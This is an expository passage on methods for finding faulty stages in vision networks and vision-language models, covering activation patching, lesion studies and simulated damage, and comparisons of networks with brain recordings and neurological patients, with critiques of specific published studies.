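In the toy network that names mugs and kettles, a drawn kettle sets the surface unit to 0 and the outline unit to −1, and the readout uses only the surface unit. Patching in the surface unit's value from a photograph of a kettle, −1, produces the right name. Patching in the outline unit's value changes nothing, because it was already −1 and the readout doesn't use it. The patches therefore correctly identify which unit the network uses, but they would not reveal that the outline unit holds enough information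 to name the drawing. A probe or a new readout could test that.

In a VLM, a researcher can patch the image positions and the last position, where the model produces its answer, at each layer. If patching the image positions restores the right answer only up to layer 15, and patching the last position restores it only from layer 20 on, then the information needed for the answer has left the image positions by about layer 15 and reached the last position by about layer 20. A patch may fail because it was applied too early or too late for that position, so a failure at one layer is weak evidence without results from the others.

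Published results differ on where the critical components are. For models that write answers, *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) places failures in the middle-to-late layers that combine image and text, but for models that match images to captions, it places them near the output.

### Blue bananas

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied why a VLM calls a blue banana yellow. The model may have failed to register the colour, or it may have registered it but answered from its knowledge of bananas. They tested ten open VLMs on 493 images of objects in the wrong colour.

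They first compared each model's activity for the altured image with its activity for an ordinary one. If failures came from poor perception, this gap should have been smaller when the model failed by giving the usual colour. In six models the gap did not differ significantly between successes and failures. Of the other four, one had a larger gap for successes and three had a larger gap for failures. Linear probes could also read the colour from early layers about equally well in both cases.

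For the patching experiment, they used nine of the models, with 100 images for each. While the model processed an image such as a blue banana, they inserted activity from the ordinary image, a yellow banana, at a layer near the point where the model starts to prefer the visible colour to the usual one. The table shows how many of the 100 answers changed from the visible colour to the usual one in four of the models.

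| | All positions | Image positions only | Text positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2 | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Across the nine models, patching all positions changed 60% to 84% of answers in this way, and patching only the last position changed 0% to 1%.

The high figures for all positions are expected because that patch covers a complete cut and should reproduce the answer to the ordinary image. They fall short of 100% partly because a model that already called the blue banana yellow had no correct answer for the patch to change. Among the images that each model first got right, 79% to 94% of answers changed.

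The comparison between positions is much more useful. At this depth, most of the models still held the colour in the image positions and had not yet copied it to the last one. At the final layer, however, the last position alone determines the answer, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues are too broad in concluding that patching the last position, the usual method for language models, does not work for VLMs.

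They also conclude that text positions have no causal effect, which does not fit the result for Qwen2-VL. Patching the image positions changed 57 answers and patching the text positions changed none, but patching everything changed 82. So for at least 25 images, patching the text positions must have made a difference when the image positions were also patched, probably because some of the colour information had already spread to the text positions.

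The experiment turned right answers into wrong ones, which shows that the models use the colour information in the image positions. It is much less clear that the experiment tested the influence of prior knowledge. The donor image showed a yellow banana, so a model that answered "yellow" after the patch may just have reported the inserted colour. A green banana would have been a better donor, because an answer of "green" would reflect the inserted colour, while "yellow" would more likely come from the model's knowledge of bananas.

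Patching in the other direction would test whether the failure can be repaired. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches in both directions between runs in which the model follows the image and runs in which it follows its prior knowledge. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried a different repair, adding a fixed pattern of activity that should favour the visible answer. At best it improved accuracy by 3.8%, and in some setups it made the model worse. They have good evidence that the models register the colour, but they have not shown which later component fails to use it.

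### A repair that could hardly succeed

In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) patched activity from successes into failures in three vision-language models, which answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph. In 68% to 91% of their errors, the right answer was the model's leading candidate at some middle layer. Yet patching at those layers corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL and at most one of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the middle layers encode the answer but the final prediction does not depend on it.

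The choice of donors undermines this conclusion. Zhang used only donors whose correct answer differed from the receiver's, so that a donor could not simply transfer its own "yes" to the receiver. But because there are only two answers, when the model wrongly says "no" for the receiver, the donor is an image for which it correctly says "no". The patch therefore inserts activity from a "no" run into another "no" run, and there is little reason to expect this to produce a "yes".

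The claim that the middle layers encode the answer is also doubtful. The correct answer was the top candidate at a middle layer in 95% to 100% of cases when a model wrongly output "no", but in under 5% when it wrongly output "yes". Middle layers that ranked "yes" first for every image would produce the same result, and a ranking that never changes carries no information about the image.

Multiple-choice questions would avoid the problem with donors. Suppose the donor is a photograph of a kettle, with "kettle" as option B, and the receiver is a drawing of a kettle, with "kettle" as option D. If the model answers D because of the patch, the patch has transferred something about the object, whereas if the model answers B, the patch has transferred only the letter.

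### Unfamiliar activity and spare copies

Setting a unit to zero can put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Suppose one unit has an activity of 5 for every image, and the readout outputs "mug" if s + u − 5 is positive and "kettle" otherwise, where u is that unit's activity and s is +1 for mugs and −1 for kettles. The unit carries no information about the image, but setting it to zero makes the total −4 for mugs and −6 for kettles, so the network labels every image a kettle. Replacing u with its average value, 5, would have no effect. A researcher should check that a lesion has similar effects when the units are set to their average activity, or to their activity on another image, instead of zero. Patching has a milder version of the same problem, because a mixture of two images' activity may also be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

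Redundancy can completely hide a unit's role. If two units both encode the outline as +1 or −1, and the readout uses the sign of their sum, silencing either one leaves every answer unchanged. Single-unit lesions would therefore wrongly suggest that neither matters, even though silencing both removes the readout's information about the outline. Researchers can check for redundancy by lesioning or patching several units or layers together. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its patching experiment on Qwen3-VL-4B with three neighbouring layers at a time and found the same overall pattern as with single layers, so redundancy between adjacent layers does not seem to have distorted that result.

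### Simulated damage and real causes

How researchers damage the network can also matter. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) compared five methods in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*: cutting connections, removing units, adding noise to the weights, adding noise to the units' activity, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor. Earlier researchers had usually picked one and assumed the choice made no difference.

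Guest and colleagues re-examined a network that names animals and artefacts. In the original work, cutting connections impaired naming in general, while adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more than artefacts. The network's designers matched these two kinds of damage to two brain diseases. Guest and colleagues reproduced the pattern in only one of two attempts. When they trained the network on an older set of items and cut connections, naming was impaired more for artefacts than for animals. The pattern depended on statistical properties of the training items, such as the average number of features that animals and artefacts had. In another network, which carries out routine sequences of actions, every method of damage except shrinking the weights had equivalent effects.

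A researcher who finds a selective loss should therefore try at least one other method of damage before attributing the loss to the lesioned part. All of these methods except shrinking the weights involve chance, so Guest and colleagues also recommend making many lesions at each level of severity and reporting the average. This helps guard against the freak cases that Juola and Plunkett found among their damaged copies.

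Even if a lesion reproduces a failure exactly, the failure may have a different cause. In *Modeling Neurodegeneration in silico With Deep Learning*, Tuladhar, Moore and colleagues (2021) simulated posterior cortical atrophy, a form of Alzheimer's disease that affects vision. They gradually cut random connections in 25 copies of a convolutional network. Accuracy at recognizing 100 kinds of object fell after they cut 0.2% of the connections and reached chance by 30%. With mild damage, the networks tended to confuse similar things, such as two kinds of flower, which Tuladhar and colleagues compare to a patient mistaking a fork for a knife.

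However, about 39% of the undamaged networks' errors also fell within the right group of objects, compared with 5% expected by chance, and this rate stayed the same until the damage passed 1.3%. Mild damage made errors more common without changing their kind, which means many other faults could make the networks resemble the patients equally well. Tuladhar and colleagues acknowledge that other forms of damage might fit the disease better, and that a brain reorganises itself as the disease advances, which their networks could not do.

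Silencing the units that respond to outlines could make a network that names drawings well fail on them, but this wouldn't show why another network fails on drawings. In that network, the outline units might be silent on drawings, or they might be active but not used by the readout. Inserting their activity from photographs of the same objects would help to separate the two explanations, since it should restore the right names only if the readout uses those units.

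## Comparing a network's failures with those of brains

Tuladhar and colleagues damaged a network to learn about a brain disease. Other researchers compare networks with healthy people, patients and monkeys. They may want to support any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a network fails as people do, that its stages correspond to brain areas, or that a fault in it explains a patient's deficit.

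| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The network fails as people do | Both fail on the same images more often than their accuracies predict, and both react alike when a tester changes one property of the image |
| Its stages correspond to brain areas | Each area's activity matches one stage better than the others, and the match survives new images and the removal of confounds |
| Its fault explains a patient's deficit | Damage to the matching stage reproduces what the patient has lost and spares what the patient can still do, and damage elsewhere does not |

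Error consistency can show that a network and a person fail on the same inputs, but it gives no information about brain areas. Explaining a patient's deficit usually also requires matching the network's stages to brain areas, because otherwise the researcher has no principled way to choose which stage to damage.

### A yardstick for the ventral stream

The most useful comparison so far concerns perirhinal cortex, an area at the far end of the ventral stream that supports memory. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it also contributes to perception. Barense and Lee (2021), in *Perception and memory in the medial temporal lobe*, call where perception ends and memory begins one of the most enduring questions in cognitive neuroscience. People and animals with perirhinal damage failed some visual tests and passed others. One explanation was that the area matters only for "complex" images,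 but nobody had an independent measure of complexity, so when a patient passed a test, one side could conclude that perception does not need perirhinal cortex, and the other that the images were too simple.

Bonnen, Yamins and Wagner (2020), in *When the ventral visual stream is not enough*, used a network to supply the missing estimate of how well the ventral stream could do the patients' task without help from perirhinal cortex. They took a convolutional network trained on photographs and found the layers that best predicted recordings from inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late part of the monkey ventral stream. They then trained a linear readout on such a layer to do the task, and used its accuracy as the estimate.

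Bonnen and colleagues modelled 29 published experiments in which people discriminated between images shown at the same time, which keeps demands on memory low. The network's accuracy closely matched that of people with perirhinal damage, and people without that damage did better than both. They found this match after setting aside stimuli that they describe as misclassified, so it depends partly on that exclusion.

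In a further experiment, each trial showed two pictures of one object from different angles and one of a second object, and the task was to pick the odd one out. Healthy people did better than a linear readout of neurons in monkey IT. The readout's accuracy is only a lower limit on what IT can support, because the electrodes sampled a small part of it and a more powerful readout might have done better. But these limitations don't explain why perirhinal damage lowers people's performance to about the network's level.

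Experiments on monkeys seemed to contradict the human results. Eldridge, Matsumoto and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE*, trained monkeys to sort images that blended a cat and a dog in different proportions. Removing area TE, which is part of IT, badly impaired the animals when they first saw a new set of images, but removing rhinal cortex, which includes perirhinal cortex, did not. The researchers concluded that perception needs area TE but not rhinal cortex.

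Mark Eldridge later revised that conclusion with Tyler Bonnen in *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, for which they gave the same images to the network. Its choices at each proportion of cat and dog closely followed those of three undamaged monkeys (R² = 0.98) and three with rhinal lesions (R² = 0.99). If a readout of the ventral stream is enough for the task, losing perirhinal cortex should not affect performance, whatever that area does.

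| Without damage | With perirhinal damage | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the network | About equal to the network | Perirhinal cortex may contribute to perception |
| Better than the network | Still better than the network | Another area is responsible for the advantage |
| About equal to the network | About equal to the network | The test cannot settle the question |

The monkeys' results belong in the last row, so they are no longer evidence against a perceptual role for perirhinal cortex, but they do not support one either.

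Part of the network's success came from the images, because neighbouring blends looked so alike that a linear readout of the raw pixels also predicted the monkeys' average performance well (R² = 0.94). Bonnen and Eldridge therefore trained the readouts on some cat-and-dog pairs and tested them on others. The pixel readout then no longer predicted the monkeys' choices (R² = 0.05), but the network readout still did (R² = 0.87 for the lesioned monkeys and 0.88 for the others).

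The network matched the monkeys less well on individual images. Some blends were consistently harder than others for all the monkeys, even at the same proportion of cat and dog. Bonnen and Eldridge report that the network did not reproduce this pattern the way another monkey would have. So the network can estimate how hard a whole test is for the ventral stream even if it doesn't fail on the same images as the monkeys.

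### A woman who cannot recognise faces

PS, a former kindergarten teacher, suffered a head injury in 1992 that damaged two brain regions important for recognising faces. She has trouble recognising her husband, her children and herself. She can tell a face from other objects and names objects easily. She also scores perfectly on the Birmingham Object Recognition Battery, including the kinds of low-level comparison that the VLMs of 2024 did badly on.

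In *Neural computations in prosopagnosia*, Faghel-Soubeyrand, Richoz and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of PS and 18 controls while they looked at 49 pictures, 24 of them faces. For every 4 milliseconds of the recording, they used a classifier to tell each pair of pictures apart by the pattern of activity. They took its performance as a measure of the distance between the two pictures in that person's brain. They then compared these 1,176 distances with the distances at each layer of AlexNet, a form of representational similarity analysis.

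PS's brain activity matched layers 6 and 7 less well than the controls' did, mostly from about 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Between about 70 and 100 milliseconds, it matched the early layers better than the controls' did. The late difference also appeared with two other networks, but the early difference appeared only with a version of AlexNet trained on a more natural selection of images.

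The early differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested eight layers at about 200 moments without correcting for the number of tests. At the 5% level, around 80 of the 1,600 comparisons would be significant even if PS were no different from the controls, and they would tend to come in short runs because activity changes little within 4 milliseconds. The early differences lasted between 8 and 28 milliseconds. The difference at layer 7 is much harder to attribute to chance because it lasted about 200 milliseconds and then returned.

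In another analysis, which did not require a network, Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues compared each person's brain activity at different moments. PS's early patterns persisted unusually long, as if later processing had changed them less. This happened for comparisons that involved faces but not for pairs of other pictures, so the result is more closely related to her deficit, which affects only faces.

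The study used AlexNet as a scale running from simple features to complex ones. It did not damage the network, so it does not show that a fault in the late layers would cause PS's difficulties. To test that, a researcher could disable units in those layers and check whether the network stopped distinguishing individual faces but could still name objects and tell faces from other things. Dobs and colleagues did something close to this when they disabled the filters that mattered most for faces, but they were not trying to reproduce a particular patient's profile.

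### Stroke and the match with CLIP

CLIP, trained on captioned images, often predicts activity in visual cortex better than networks trained on images alone. This might mean that language influences human vision, or only that CLIP learns relations between objects from captions, while people learn them by looking. In *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by studying people with damaged connections between vision and language.

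One study compared three networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50. CLIP had learned from images with captions, a standard ResNet from images with category labels, and MoCo from images alone. The participants were 33 stroke patients whose ventral visual cortex was largely undamaged. In a scanner, they viewed grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each was normally red. The researchers measured how well each network matched activity in the patients' visual cortex. They also estimated the condition of the nerve fibres that link visual cortex to six language regions.

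Damage to one of these links, the one to the left angular gyrus, was associated with a poorer match for CLIP and a better match for MoCo. Adjusted for total injury size, the correlation between fibre condition and the match was 0.41 for CLIP and −0.51 for MoCo. Fibres leading to the right angular gyrus, which is less specialised for language, showed no such relationship.

This design has an advantage over an ordinary comparison between a network and a brain. If CLIP's success had nothing to do with language, we would have little reason to expect it to depend on a connection to a language region. But the evidence is still a correlation across patients, whose injuries were not randomly assigned. The regression for the left angular gyrus had a p-value of 0.020, which misses the threshold of about 0.008 that a standard correction for testing six links would require.

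CLIP had also learned from far more images than the other two networks. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore compared a smaller CLIP with a network that had learned from the same images without captions. CLIP's advantage again correlated with healthier fibres on the left (0.34), but not significantly on the right (0.18). These two correlations are too close to show a real difference between the sides. If we treat them as independent, they differ by only about 0.7 standard errors, compared with 2.1 in the main analysis.

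The patients were right 90% of the time and the healthy controls 92%, which is not a significant difference. The researchers chose an easy task so that they could measure normal object processing. The results therefore bear on how visual cortex represents objects, but there was no visual deficit to explain. They also leave open whether language influences vision from moment to moment or visual cortex reorganised after the stroke.

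### Good predictions from the wrong features

The main objection to such comparisons is that two systems can match closely and still work differently. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) borrow an example from Guest and Martin in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two have different mechanisms.

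Marin Dujmović and colleagues produced a misleading match between a network and a monkey. They added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, whose position depended on the object's category. If cats and dogs produce similar activity in the monkey and cars produce quite different activity, the researchers could put the patches for cats and dogs close together and the patch for cars far away. A network that sorted the photographs by patch position would then represent cats and dogs as similar and cars as different, as the monkey does. With suitable positions, such networks matched monkey IT as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

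The same problem can arise without a planted patch. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture go together, so a network's texture features can predict a brain area's response to shape. Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, found that networks with quite different designs could all predict activity in human IT. Bowers and colleagues add that even untrained networks often do fairly well. A good prediction does not identify the features behind it, as with the two mappings whose lesions had a correlation of only 0.149.

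Benchmarks can also hide the failures needed for a diagnosis. One set of human data in Brain-Score came from an experiment that presented objects as photographs and line drawings, but the benchmark averages over all the conditions. A network that failed only on drawings could receive the same score as one that was slightly worse at everything. Rankings are also unstable, as networks' scores on Brain-Score's two benchmarks for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, had a correlation of only 0.42.

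Bowers and colleagues therefore prefer controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one property of an image and compares the effects. Networks often react differently from people:

- Nicholas Baker and colleagues altered silhouettes of objects such as a camel. Networks did worse when the outline became jagged than when the parts were in the wrong places. People showed the opposite pattern.
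- People who had learned to recognise objects made of a few lines usually noticed when one line moved from above another to below it. They were less likely to notice larger changes that preserved such relations. Networks confused both kinds of altered object with the originals, even after training on the relations.
- People find it harder to judge whether two short vertical lines are aligned when a square surrounds them. Adding more squares on either side makes the task easier again, probably because people group the squares together and separate them from the lines. Standard networks do not show this recovery.

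These results are better evidence about mechanisms than an overall prediction score, because each rules out some explanations. A network that tolerates misplaced parts cannot be relying heavily on overall shape. But we cannot identify the stage responsible from these results alone.

### Do the layers line up with brain areas?

If a network's stages correspond to those of the ventral stream, early layers should best match early areas and late layers should best match late ones. Bonnen and Eldridge found this order in monkey recordings. A layer after the third block of their network best matched V4, an intermediate area, and a layer in the fifth block best matched IT, a late one.

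Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam did not find the same order in people. Bowers and colleagues report that only early layers and V1 matched closely for familiar objects, and that no layer matched any area well for unfamiliar ones. The result held for a wide range of networks, including CORnet-S, whose design imitates the areas of the ventral stream. A correspondence established with familiar objects may therefore not support inferences about the unfamiliar images on which a network fails.

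Even a correct order would not show that the brain uses the features that match. Sexton and Love proposed a stricter test, which resembles activation patching with a brain as the source of the activations. A researcher records a person's brain activity as they view an image, uses a linear formula to convert it into activity for one layer of a network, and inserts it there. If the later layers can then name the object, the brain activity contained information that the network could use after the conversion.

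The networks named objects more accurately than chance, but *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, points out that accuracy fell from about 80% to below 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to below 2% in another. Despite this drop, the networks and brains could still correspond, because brain scans are noisy and the formula that converts brain activity into network activity may lose information. The above-chance accuracy is also hard to interpret, because if every cat in the training images has fur, the formula could learn to convert brain activity for a cat's shape into network activity for fur.

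An image of a cat with an elephant's skin could reveal this kind of translation. People call it a cat, but many networks classify it as an elephant. Suppose the network outputs "elephant" when given the image directly but "cat" when given a person's brain activity for the same image. The formula would then have translated between different features, and the layer would not represent the image as that brain area does.

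Processing in the brain also follows a less strict order in time than a chain of layers suggests. In the study of PS, the matches between brain activity and different layers began to peak at similar times. Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues attribute this to feedback, because scalp signals mix activity moving up the visual system with activity returning from later areas. A brain area can therefore contain information that a later area computed, whereas an early layer of a feedforward network cannot.

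### Replies to Bowers and colleagues

The article by Bowers and colleagues drew many published commentaries. Several commentators took it as a call for psychologists to abandon deep networks. Bowers and colleagues replied that they had recommended continuing to work on these networks, with changes to their design and training, alongside other kinds of model.

Researchers disagree about the value of vision models that cannot process photographs. Spratling regards the ability to process images as a minimum requirement for a model of vision. Love and Mok object to "toy models" that researchers never have to test outside a narrow problem. Summerfield and Thompson complain that a model of crowding typically cannot explain other effects. Bowers and colleagues answer that current networks can explain neither crowding nor those other effects, and that a model that processes simple drawings may still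 explain something that a photograph classifier cannot.

Others attribute the differences to what networks learn from. People see objects move, handle them and use vision to act, whereas a typical network learns to label still photographs. Better training might therefore make networks more humanlike. Bowers and colleagues agree that this is worth trying, but cite an experiment in which training was not enough. Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues first trained a network to rely on shape, then taught it new categories that it could distinguish either by shape or by another cue, such as the colour of one segment. The network relied on the other cue, even when they froze 49 of its 50 layers, while people given the same task relied on shape.

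Love and Mok also see little value in refuting models that everyone knows are incomplete. They would rather ask which available model is most probable given the data. Bowers and colleagues reply that the answer depends on which data are considered. If the comparison includes the controlled experiments, models that cannot process photographs may often do better.

The two sides are partly pursuing different goals. Someone who wants to predict how people will respond to ordinary photographs has good reason to value a network that handles thousands of them. A researcher who wants to infer a faulty stage from a pattern of failures needs the controlled experiments to find out which property of the image caused those failures. Some of these experiments show similarities between networks and people. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that some networks trained without labels misjudge how glossy a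 surface is in the same way as people, and that networks trained on photographs are sensitive to many of the shape features that psychologists consider important for recognising objects.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) take an intermediate position in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describing deep networks as "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects at a glance. They distinguish a tool, which helps researchers study a system, from a model, which embodies a theory of that system. In these terms, the network in the perirhinal studies is mainly a tool. It can usefully estimate the ventral stream's limits even if it reaches its answers differently. Anyone claiming that one of its layers performs the function of area TE would be treating it as a model and would need more evidence.

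A test of 52 networks on 17 sets of unfamiliar images is part of the case for "promising". Networks trained on at least 14 million images were nearly as accurate as people overall, and two were more accurate. But even the best networks agreed with people about which images were hard only about half as well as people agreed with each other. Xu, Dickens and colleagues still found a gap in 2026, so higher accuracy has not removed it.

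Wichmann and Geirhos also advise vision scientists to stop using AlexNet as their standard network, because newer ones resemble people more closely on most measures. The study of PS used AlexNet and another older network. Repeating its analysis with newer networks would show whether the reduced match comes from late visual processing in general or from the features of those two networks.

### Time, feedback and experience

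A person who looks at a picture for several seconds can move their eyes about three times a second and use feedback from later brain areas to reinterpret what they saw. A feedforward network processes the image once. If people do better than the network under these conditions, the network's features may be adequate, and the gap may come only from its processing the image once.

In their experiments, Wichmann and Geirhos show people each image for only 200 milliseconds, follow it with a pattern that interrupts further processing, and require a quick response. These measures reduce feedback as far as such an experiment can, although they may not eliminate it. A researcher could give the same test with and without the time limit. If people perform like the network at 200 milliseconds but much better after several seconds, feedback or repeated looking is a likely explanation for their advantage.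 If they are much better than the network even at 200 milliseconds, the difference probably lies in the features or in how the readout uses them.

This also affects the perirhinal results, because a single pass through a network leaves out feedback within the ventral stream itself and so may underestimate what the ventral stream can do. Bonnen and Eldridge list the lack of such recurrent processing as one possible reason the network did not match the monkeys on individual images. They also mention that networks lack the sharp central vision and coarse peripheral vision of primates.

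Bowers and colleagues cite evidence that adults name line drawings as quickly as colour photographs, and that infants can recognise drawings the first time they see any. The photograph network named few drawings until its later layers had trained on thousands of them. Lack of practice with drawings is a poor explanation for this difference between the network and people, since the infants had no practice either. But the infants had seen real objects move, overlap and turn, which could have taught them to find outlines.

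### Similar failures and harmless differences

The models that misread overlapping letters in the clinical tests seem to resemble people who cannot identify a letter in the corner of their eye when others surround it, since nearby shapes interfere with recognition in both cases. Both failures could have the same cause, for example features that combine information over too wide an area, but the models might instead have lost spatial detail in the connector or assigned strokes to the wrong letter.

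A tester could repeat the experiment with the squares on a VLM. In people, additional squares reduce the interference because they form a group of their own. If adding squares also improved the VLM's accuracy, grouping would become a more plausible explanation for both effects. If its accuracy fell further, the model's failure would have a different cause from people's, even though both fail under one of the same conditions.

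A difference from people is a fault only if it harms performance on the task. Networks that do not show the Müller-Lyer illusion differ from people, but a machine that measures lines should not show it. Networks can also learn arbitrary labels for about a million images of random noise, which no person could do. This ability matters to someone who wants a model of human learning, and it may help explain how networks memorise their training images, but it does not indicate a damaged stage.

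Whether reliance on texture is harmful depends on the network's purpose. A network that identifies fabrics from close-up photographs may work well without representing overall shape. The same network would fail at naming drawings, and comparing it with people could help to explain why. But the researcher would still have to test its early stages on drawings to decide whether they are adequate for that task, because this can't be determined from how closely they match human brain activity.
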